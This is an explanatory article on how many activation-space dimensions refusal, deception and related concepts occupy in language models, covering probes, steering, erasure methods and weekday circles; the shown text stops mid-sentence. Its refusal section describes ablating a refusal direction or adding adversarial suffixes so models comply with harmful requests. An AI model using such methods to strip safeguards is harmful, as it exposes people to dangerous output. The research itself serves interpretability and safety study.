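# How many dimensions refusal, deception, sycophancy and situational awareness occupy inside language models

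## What it means for a concept to have one dimension or several

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, consists of looking for human concepts in those numbers, such as whether a text is in French, whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Some of these concepts matter a good deal for safety, including refusal (declining a request), strategic deception (misleading someone in pursuit of a goal, not merely stating something false), sycophancy (agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances).

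If a concept such as refusal corresponds to one direction in a model's activations, a developer can monitor it with a single score and suppress it with a single edit. If it needs several directions, a monitor or edit that uses only one will miss part of it. Researchers use "dimension" in at least four senses, and a concept can have one dimension in one sense and several in another.

### Activations and directions

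An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. In Llama-2-7B, it has 4,096 entries. Most studies take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. A direction is a vector of length one in this space. The component of an activation x along a direction r is the number r·x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Its dimension is the maximum number of independent directions in it, so a line has dimension one and a plane has dimension two.

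The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's language models. In early word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman", suggesting that a single direction represented gender. This idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. They distinguish a strong version (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some features are). The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is hard to refute because success with one feature in one model implies little about other features or models. Each concept therefore has to be examined separately.

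The linear representation hypothesis is ambiguous even for one concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three versions of it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen, all lie along one line. The second is that a linear readout can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept while leaving other concepts alone.

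Most of the directions in this literature come from one of two methods. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it, scaled to length one when only the direction matters. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its component along one learned direction. Researchers often measure how well either kind of direction detects a concept by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

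There are also two standard ways to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to activations, x' = x + αr, to make a behaviour more or less likely. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction,

x' = x − r(r·x),

to test whether the model depends on it.

### Four questions that share a word

The reading dimension of a concept is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace from which linear probes can read it across all the datasets considered. Adding a dataset can raise this number but never lower it, so two studies with different data may report different reading dimensions without contradicting each other.

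How many directions it takes to control a behaviour is a separate question. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the dimension of the smallest subspace that can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour. Adding directions from the subspace should produce the behaviour on prompts that would not normally elicit it, ablating the whole subspace should stop it on prompts that would, and the answers have to stay coherent. A behaviour is t-dimensional in this sense if control improves up to t directions and then levels off.

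The number of dimensions needed to read a concept may differ from the number needed to control it. A network can carry information that its later layers never use, in which case a probe can read the concept accurately but steering along the probe's direction does nothing. Probes also pick up whatever correlates with the concept in the training data. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French could also pick up maleness, and steering with it would then affect both.

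Another count is the number of directions along which a concept's examples vary. It is usually measured with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Harmful requests differ in topic, length and tone, so their activations spread widely even if harmfulness itself is simple. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective dimension of its activations at under 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. This figure describes how the data vary, not how many truth directions there are. The largest components may even be irrelevant to the concept. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) searched Llama-2-7B for a direction that changes the model's answer about a person's birth year. Activations had a variance of 3.83 along the best probe's direction, which was largely unrelated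 to the top principal component, where the variance was 25,570.

Finally, a concept may or may not split into simpler features. An irreducible feature has two or more dimensions and does not split into independent or mutually exclusive lower-dimensional features. A plane with language on one axis and tense on the other is reducible, because it holds two independent one-dimensional features. A circle does not split this way, because the value of one coordinate restricts the other. The standard candidate for an irreducible feature is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that a feature can occupy a plane and still be linear, because a plane is a subspace.

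### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 1), which has length √5, so the unit difference-in-means direction is r = (2, 1)/√5.

Steering adds the full difference, (2, 1), to the harmless average, (1, 0), which gives the harmful average, (3, 1). Ablation subtracts each average's component along r. For the harmful average, that component has length 7/√5, so ablation subtracts (2.8, 1.4). For the harmless average, it has length 2/√5, so ablation subtracts (0.8, 0.4). Both averages end up at (0.2, −0.4).

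The model also has a second kind of refusal, in which it declines requests it has no means of fulfilling, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. These requests average (0, 2), and their difference from the harmless average is (−1, 2). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Between (2, 1) and (−1, 2) it is 0. Ablating r moves the impossible requests to (−0.8, 1.6) and the harmless ones to (0.2, −0.4). The difference between them is still (−1, 2), so the ablation leaves the second kind of refusal intact.

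Whether refusal has two dimensions here depends on whether one wants to erase it or read it. Erasing both kinds requires removing both directions, which span the whole plane. A single direction is enough to read both kinds, even though the two differences are perpendicular. Along (1, 3)/√10, the harmful and impossible requests both average about 1.9 and the harmless ones about 0.3, so one threshold catches both kinds if individual requests sit close to their averages.

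The number of directions needed for control depends on how later layers use the plane, which the numbers above don't show. If later layers trigger a refusal whenever the component along (1, 3) is high, one direction controls both kinds. If they have one trigger along (2, 1) and another along (−1, 2), one direction is enough to cause a refusal, but preventing every refusal takes two.

### One label on one dataset needs one direction

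Ablation in the example made two averages coincide, which left no information about harmfulness that a linear probe could use. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of a label can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss function, including the one commonly used to train probes.

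The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class average. With a convex loss, Jensen's inequality then implies that the average loss is never lower than it would be if every example were replaced by its class average. If the class averages coincide, this replacement turns every example into the same point, where the predictor can only output a constant, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss.

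A yes/no label gives only two average activations, and one vector separates them, so removing that direction removes everything a linear probe could use. LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues built on the theorem, also removes at most one direction for such a label, but it uses an oblique projection chosen to change the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary removal of a steering direction is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction. For labels with more classes, LEACE removes at most one direction fewer than the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from the language model BERT when they erased 18 part-of-speech tags.

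So linear probes on a single yes/no dataset cannot show that a concept needs several dimensions. Evidence for extra dimensions may come from further datasets or labels, as it did with the impossible requests, or from interventions, if a model has to be pushed along several directions before its behaviour changes reliably. It may also come from non-linear structure. For example, if harmful requests lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are (0, 0) and every linear probe fails, but the rule "the first entry is larger in absolute value than the second" separates them perfectly.

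A concept can also appear non-linear because its label was badly chosen. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

The theorem has limits, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work through. It holds for the data on which one computed the averages, and new data may differ. It concerns loss and not ranking. Suppose a score gives 0 to every positive example, −1 to two thirds of the negatives and 2 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the positive example still outranks the negative one two times in three, an AUROC of 0.67. (A probe fitted to optimality on that same data with the usual logistic loss would output a constant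 and score exactly 0.5.)

Subgroups are the more serious problem. In the plane example, pooling equal numbers of harmful and impossible requests under the single label "refused" gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), which differs from the harmless average along (1, 3). Ablating that direction moves both the refused and the harmless averages to (0.9, −0.3), so the label is no longer linearly readable in the pool. But the harmful requests now average (2.4, −0.8) and the impossible ones (−0.6, 0.2), on opposite sides of the harmless average, so the label is still readable when either kind is compared with the harmless requests separately. He and colleagues proved a general version for two associated yes/no labels. If erasure linearly hides one label both overall and within each value of the other, it also removes all linear signal for the other.

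Their experiments used image models, and they found such leftovers in all four general-purpose encoders they tested on photographs of faces. After LEACE was applied to chest X-rays, an attack on the whole population did worse than inference from the diagnosis alone, but the presence of a chest tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Language-model concepts such as deception also group different kinds of case under one label, so the same could easily happen with them.

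### Why repeated removal overcounts

Some of the larger dimension counts in this area come from iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to remove gender from word vectors. One trains a linear classifier for the label, removes the classifier's direction from all the vectors, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing. Each direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

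Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on standard word vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The researchers concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

That conclusion does not follow for a two-way label, since one direction is always enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed this experimentally in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, before the theorem appeared. They repeated the gender tests and found that removing the mean difference once achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP scored better on some other tests, but adding random removals after the single targeted one produced the same improvement. Neither method removed non-linear information. A small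 neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the single removal.

INLP takes so many rounds because a classifier's direction is usually not the difference between the averages. The classifier in these experiments, a support vector machine, separates two classes by the widest gap, so its direction depends mostly on the examples near the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier might well use the horizontal axis, which separates (3, 1) from (1, 0). Removing that axis leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), which still differ. A second classifier finds the vertical axis, and removing that leaves nothing. INLP has then returned two directions for a label that needed one, and it has also removed the impossible requests' difference.

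In a space with thousands of dimensions, this process can take many rounds. If a classifier's direction makes an angle θ with the difference between the averages, removing that direction leaves a difference sin θ times as long. At 60° that is 87% of the original length, and ten rounds at the same angle would still leave about a quarter. A worse classifier gives a larger angle, so more dimensions have to be removed, and the number removed therefore depends partly on how the classifier was chosen. It also grows with the number of classes. In the part-of-speech experiment, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and after that a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

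INLP does show that many directions can be used to read a concept even when only one is needed. This is because any direction that is not perpendicular to the mean difference carries some information about the label.

### Why a small cosine proves little

Another common argument for several dimensions relies on the angle between directions. A researcher estimates a direction for deception from each of two datasets, finds that the two directions have a cosine similarity near zero, and infers two concepts. The worked example gives one reason to doubt this inference, since both kinds of refusal could be detected along a single direction even though their differences were perpendicular. Other reasons apply even when both datasets capture exactly the same thing.

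Noise can make two estimates of the same direction point in very different directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in magnitude, so random errors in two estimates are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise three times as long, the cosine between the estimates is about 0.1.

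Emneby and colleagues show how severe this problem can be with real activations. They used three methods to estimate a direction for birth year in Llama-2-7B from 8,000 prompts about named people. Ordinary least squares fits the best linear readout with no restriction. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights. Distributed Alignment Search trains a direction on the effect of an intervention, regardless of how well birth year can be read from it. The intervention replaces the component along the direction in one person's activation with another person's, and the test is whether the model's predicted decade of birth moves towards the second person's.

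Three methods each estimated a direction for the same concept, at the same layer of the same model. The least-squares direction was 84.7° from the one trained on interventions (a cosine of about 0.09), while the best ridge direction was only 26.3° from it (a cosine of about 0.90). Swapping along the least-squares direction gave no control, leaving the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and the intervention-trained direction reduced it to 6.4.

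The cause is visible in the formula for the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal component:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with birth year, σ² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Least squares is the case λ = 0. A component along which activations barely vary has a tiny σ², so a small accidental covariance turns into a huge weight, and thousands of such components can drag the estimate far from anything the model uses. A positive λ keeps the divisor from getting close to zero. Too large a penalty did harm again, and the researchers had to use interventions to choose its strength. Their language-model evidence comes from one model and one numerical concept, and the theory covers regression, whereas most probes for concepts like deception are logistic classifiers. Still, a near-right angle between two probes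 is now something one should expect to see now and then from the fitting procedure alone.

The least-squares probe predicted birth year less accurately than the ridge probe on held-out prompts, so an ordinary held-out test would have raised suspicion. But that test does not always work. In a toy transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out data, yet steering with it had virtually no effect.

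Cosine similarity also depends on the units used for each entry of an activation. If we multiply the second entry by three in the worked example, the two differences become (2, 3) and (−1, 6), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.73. The activations still carry the same information, and any probe can compensate by dividing its second weight by three. Park and colleagues point out that training does not determine the units at a model's final layer, because the activations and the output word vectors can be transformed together without changing any next-word probability. They proposed an alternative geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues responded to that line of work in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Their main finding was that the reported perpendicularity appears practically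 everywhere, including where it should not.

Yao and colleagues add that a difference in means is a displacement between activations, while a probe is a rule for measuring them. If the activations' second entry is tripled, the displacement's second entry also triples, but the probe's second weight has to shrink to a third to give the same output. Comparing the two by cosine therefore only makes sense after choosing a geometry. They note a related looseness in the best-known study of refusal, by Arditi and colleagues (2024), which uses one difference in means both as a displacement to add and as a direction to remove, although its length matters only when it is added.

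A better test is to train a single probe on all the datasets together and see whether it works on each of them. Ying and colleagues use this test to argue that a shared direction may exist even where separately trained probes look dissimilar and transfer badly. They also replace the plain cosine with one that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which predicts transfer between datasets much better. To test directions for control, one can intervene along each and compare the effects, though here too different vectors can steer about equally well, as Wang and colleagues found for refusal.

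## Days of the week: a concept that needs more than one dimension

Researchers usually study refusal and deception as yes/no labels, and one direction is always enough for such a label on one dataset. The days of the week are better suited to finding a feature whose dimensions belong together, because they have seven values in a fixed, repeating order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in a circle inside language models, which is now the usual standard of comparison for multidimensional features.

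### Why a week does not fit on a line

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius one, 51.4° apart.

| Day | Angle | Position | Component along a direction at 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.05 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.81 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.96 |
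| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.39 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.48 |

Adding two days means rotating by 102.9°. A rotation by φ takes a point (x, y) to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ), and here cos φ is −0.22 and sin φ is 0.97. Saturday therefore moves to (0.05 + 0.95, −0.22 + 0.22), which is (1, 0), Monday's position. The same rotation works for every day, even when the count runs past the end of the week.

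With only the horizontal coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday both sit at 0.62. But two days after Tuesday is Thursday, at −0.90, and two days after Sunday is Tuesday, at 0.62, so the coordinate alone doesn't determine where the day two days later falls. Tilting the direction by 10° gives every day its own value, but the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Other tilts scramble the week similarly, because the value falls along one side of the circle and rises along the other.

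A model needs two dimensions to place every day next to the one that follows it, as on a circle. It could tell the seven days apart with one dimension by numbering them 1 to 7 along a line, which also keeps their order within a week. But that puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, and "two days later" then means adding 2 from Monday to Friday and subtracting 5 at the weekend.

### Two tests for whether a plane splits

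Two dimensions may still hold two separate features. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a d-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The feature is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
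- The feature is a mixture: on some of the inputs b stays at zero and only a varies, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, since a dog of one breed has zero on all the other axes.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores instead. For a two-dimensional feature, the separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one coordinate gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of examples that fit in a narrow band around some line, defined by |v·f + c| < ε√(mean of (v·f + c)²), where f is the feature's value, v and c define the line, and ε was 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

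The idealised week scores well on both measures. If all days are equally common, the least informative rotation still leaves 1.95 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 2.81. No line passes through more than two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features without choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Two features would be enough to span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point on the circle. Training penalises the number of active features, so the autoencoder tends to learn many features that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring features have high cosine similarity,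 so grouping similar features should recover the whole plane.

This also means that the number of dictionary features for a concept is a poor measure of how many dimensions it has. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an autoencoder can capture a curved concept. A small group of features can together span the whole curve, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it.

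The search covered GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight one. Days and months formed circles in the right order in both, and GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group, because the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th on a combination of the two indices, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the indices differently put months at 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The researchers found few interpretable examples and could not tell whether they had failed to recognise others or there were not many to find.

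### Whether models calculate with the circle

The next experiments tested whether models use the circles. The prompts asked for sums such as two days from Monday (49 combinations) or four months from January (144). Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but could not do the task, with only 8 and 10 correct answers.

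In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues found a circle within the first five principal components of the activations at the day or month token. They then moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Changing only the circle usually worked better than replacing all five components.

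They measured the effect by subtracting the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted circle gave −2.58 on the weekday task, and the plane from the sparse autoencoder gave −2.01. But when they reused the layer-8 circles at layer 6, the fitted one had no useful effect (0.03) while the autoencoder's still gave −2.32, which suggests that the unsupervised search found a representation less tied to one layer. They also tried points inside and outside the circle at layer 5, and the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

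These interventions show that the circle can carry the identity of the starting day, but not that the model adds by rotating, as in the example above. Later work indicates that at least one model does not. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and later converts 14 to February.

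Their evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt into another. When they copied the intermediate result from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model output the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never a month. The copied activation often contained the sum even when the model had answered the month question wrongly. Both kinds of task rely on the same 28 neurons at layer 18, and setting those to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The researchers could not find a circle for the answer at the final token at layer 18, and one appeared only at layers 22–25.

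The model still uses circles when it adds, but their periods suit decimal numbers. On a circle with period T, it places a number n at the angle 360° × n/T, and Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a period of 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share the same position. The model uses the circle for days of the week to represent the input day and, later, the output day.

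### Whether the circle is continuous

Seven points can form a circle without belonging to a continuous ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes put more probability on unrelated words than on any single day.

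Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of steering at layer 2, where later layers still process the activation. The output now changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They then looked for inputs whose activations would fall between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, and had taken this as a sign that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

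As prompts became less definite about which of two days they meant, activations moved towards the centre along the line for one of the days, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day looked widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

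The sensitivity measurements are harder to interpret, because nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies states that a model uses, and part of the pattern comes from the weekday words in the model's vocabulary. The results on time, uncertainty and web text don't depend on these measurements.

If Gupta and colleagues are right that the days form seven separate spokes, the week is a less clear example of an irreducible feature than it seemed. The spokes would be seven one-dimensional features that never occur together, which is a mixture under the exact definition. The week would then count as irreducible only by degree, on the softened scores. Gupta and colleagues draw no conclusion about reducibility. They accept that the circular arrangement is real, and the cyclic order still takes two dimensions, whatever lies between the days.

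### Other curved features

Quantities with many more values also lie on curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to count the characters itself. The researchers found that it represents this count on low-dimensional curves. Families of sparse features divide the curves into stretches, much as place cells each fire when an animal is in a particular location. The model adds up token lengths to get a position on the curve, and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) then twist the curves to help make the prediction.

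A curve can take up several dimensions even when the concept would fit on a line. Wurgaft and colleagues found that activations for people's ages lie on an open curve. Distances along that curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. Ages don't cycle, so their order requires only one dimension.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a surface can be split into separate curves. It examines a model's estimates of a distribution's mean and standard deviation, which together form a curved sheet in activation space. Adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the sheet. This rules out one simple decomposition but does not test for statistical independence.

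### No safety-relevant concept has passed a comparable test

Refusal, deception, sycophancy and situational awareness have no known equivalent of the weekday result. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and deception among the features that studies report as linear. The non-linear entries include days, months, numbers and the periodic table. This division partly reflects what researchers looked for, since a study that fits one direction per concept will not find a circle. The search by Engels and colleagues also provides little evidence about refusal, because nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse.

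Several studies argue that refusal is non-linear. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in six models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal components and with two non-linear methods, t-SNE and UMAP. They then scored how well the two groups separated, where 0 means no separation and −1 means very strong separation. The best scores were between −0.40 and −0.51 with principal components and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

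Comparing PCA with t-SNE and UMAP gives only weak evidence for non-linearity. The largest principal components can miss a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep similar points together, which makes clusters stand out. The fair comparison would be with a linear probe. Hildebrandt and colleagues also saw distinct sub-clusters, but we would expect clusters that never overlap from a mixture, which is a reducible feature.

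In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly for four sets of prompts, on power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They trained generative models to learn which regions real activations occupy, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points through those regions by the straight-line distance. This ratio would be close to 1 in flat space, but it was well above 1 for many pairs of points. In the two small models they tested, steering along curved paths also changed behaviour more reliably than steering along a straight line.

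This is some evidence that straight-line steering fits these data poorly, but the ratio reflects all the variation in the activations, including differences in topic and wording unrelated to power-seeking. The ratio also rises wherever the generative models disagree, which they tend to do where data are sparse. Two tight clusters with empty space between them could therefore have a high ratio even though a single direction separates them.

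Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that refusal lies on a low-dimensional curved surface made up of many closely related directions.

Finding several directions does not show that a feature is irreducible. In the earlier worked example, harmful requests and impossible requests differed from harmless ones along perpendicular directions, so refusal occupied a plane. But each refused request was either harmful or impossible, never both, so the plane is a mixture of two one-dimensional features. If some requests were both, and the two properties varied independently, the plane would be separable instead. It would be reducible in either case, even if preventing every refusal meant removing both directions.

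The same goes for the refusal cones of up to five dimensions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which are sets of directions that all control refusal. The cones describe the effect of pushing activations along those directions, while the separability and mixture tests measure how activations are distributed without intervention. A five-dimensional cone is compatible with either outcome of those tests.

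To pass those tests, refusal's activations would have to span at least two dimensions, their coordinates would have to depend on each other however the axes are rotated, and no single line could contain most of the activations. Researchers could already run these tests on refused requests. Engels and colleagues also sketched an alternative definition based on interventions, which may suit refusal better. Under this definition, researchers would find the smallest subspace in which replacing one prompt's component with another's always makes the model give the other prompt's answer, then check whether that subspace divides into parts that work separately. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition for their own search because the alternative needs a fixed set of prompts, but such a set already exists for refusal.

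## Refusing harmful requests

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a network that continues text into an assistant. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a harmful request in all 13 chat models they tested. Most later work on the geometry of refusal starts from this result. Researchers have since disagreed mainly about how many directions it takes to control refusal, not how many it takes to detect it.

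### One direction in thirteen models

The 13 models were openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded activations at the tokens that separate the user's request from the model's reply. These tokens are the same in every conversation, and the model processes them after the whole request but before it starts to answer.

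They calculated a difference in means for each of these tokens at every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. They tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept only those that could induce refusal when added and that hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts when ablated. From these, they picked the one whose ablation reduced refusals the most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where ablating a direction might only stop the model from producing a word like "I", with which many refusals begin.

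"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" picked the best direction out of many candidates, so its experiment can show that one direction is enough, but not that it is the only one. The paper describes the result as an "existence proof".

In the main test, the models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token, refusals dropped sharply, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the answers as unsafe. In the opposite test, they added the direction at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. That answer suggests the direction may represent something closer to "this is harmful" than to "decline".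 Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means, and that "harm" or "danger" might describe it better than "refusal".

Ablation had little effect on general ability. Across five standard benchmarks, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were indistinguishable from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, all 13 models got worse, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally corrected the premise, but without the direction it offered reasons for the secrecy. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

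The researchers also checked whether the direction matters when activations aren't edited. In Qwen 1.8B, activations had a much larger component along the refusal direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The researchers then appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, to the harmful requests. This made the activations look much like those for harmless requests, whereas a random suffix of the same length made little difference. The attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was only one suffix in one small model, but it shows that the component along the direction can also fall when something other than editing activations prevents refusal.

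The direction did not account for every refusal, though. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without the direction complied with 79.9% when the prompt contained only the request. It complied with 22.6% when the prompt also included the developer's standard instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content. The same instructions barely changed Qwen 7B's compliance. In some models, then, written instructions can sustain refusals even without this direction.

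### Directions from gradient descent

A difference in means picks up everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, takes a different approach and searches for directions by their effect. The search starts from a random vector r and improves it by gradient descent, while the model itself stays fixed. It minimises a sum of three losses:

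L = λ₁L_ablation + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain

- L_ablation is low if the model answers harmful requests once r has gone from its activations.
- L_addition is low if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- L_retain is low if ablating r leaves the model's output on harmless requests unchanged. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

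The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each loss counts. The first two losses require target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated with the difference-in-means direction. They ablated this direction to get answers to harmful requests and added it to get refusals of harmless ones.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the new directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and subtracting them worked better on average. The new directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means but only to 51.4 with the new direction, and across seven models the loss was 40% smaller on average. So some of the lost truthfulness in the earlier experiments probably came from how Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction, rather than from the loss of refusal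 itself.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. They looked for N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

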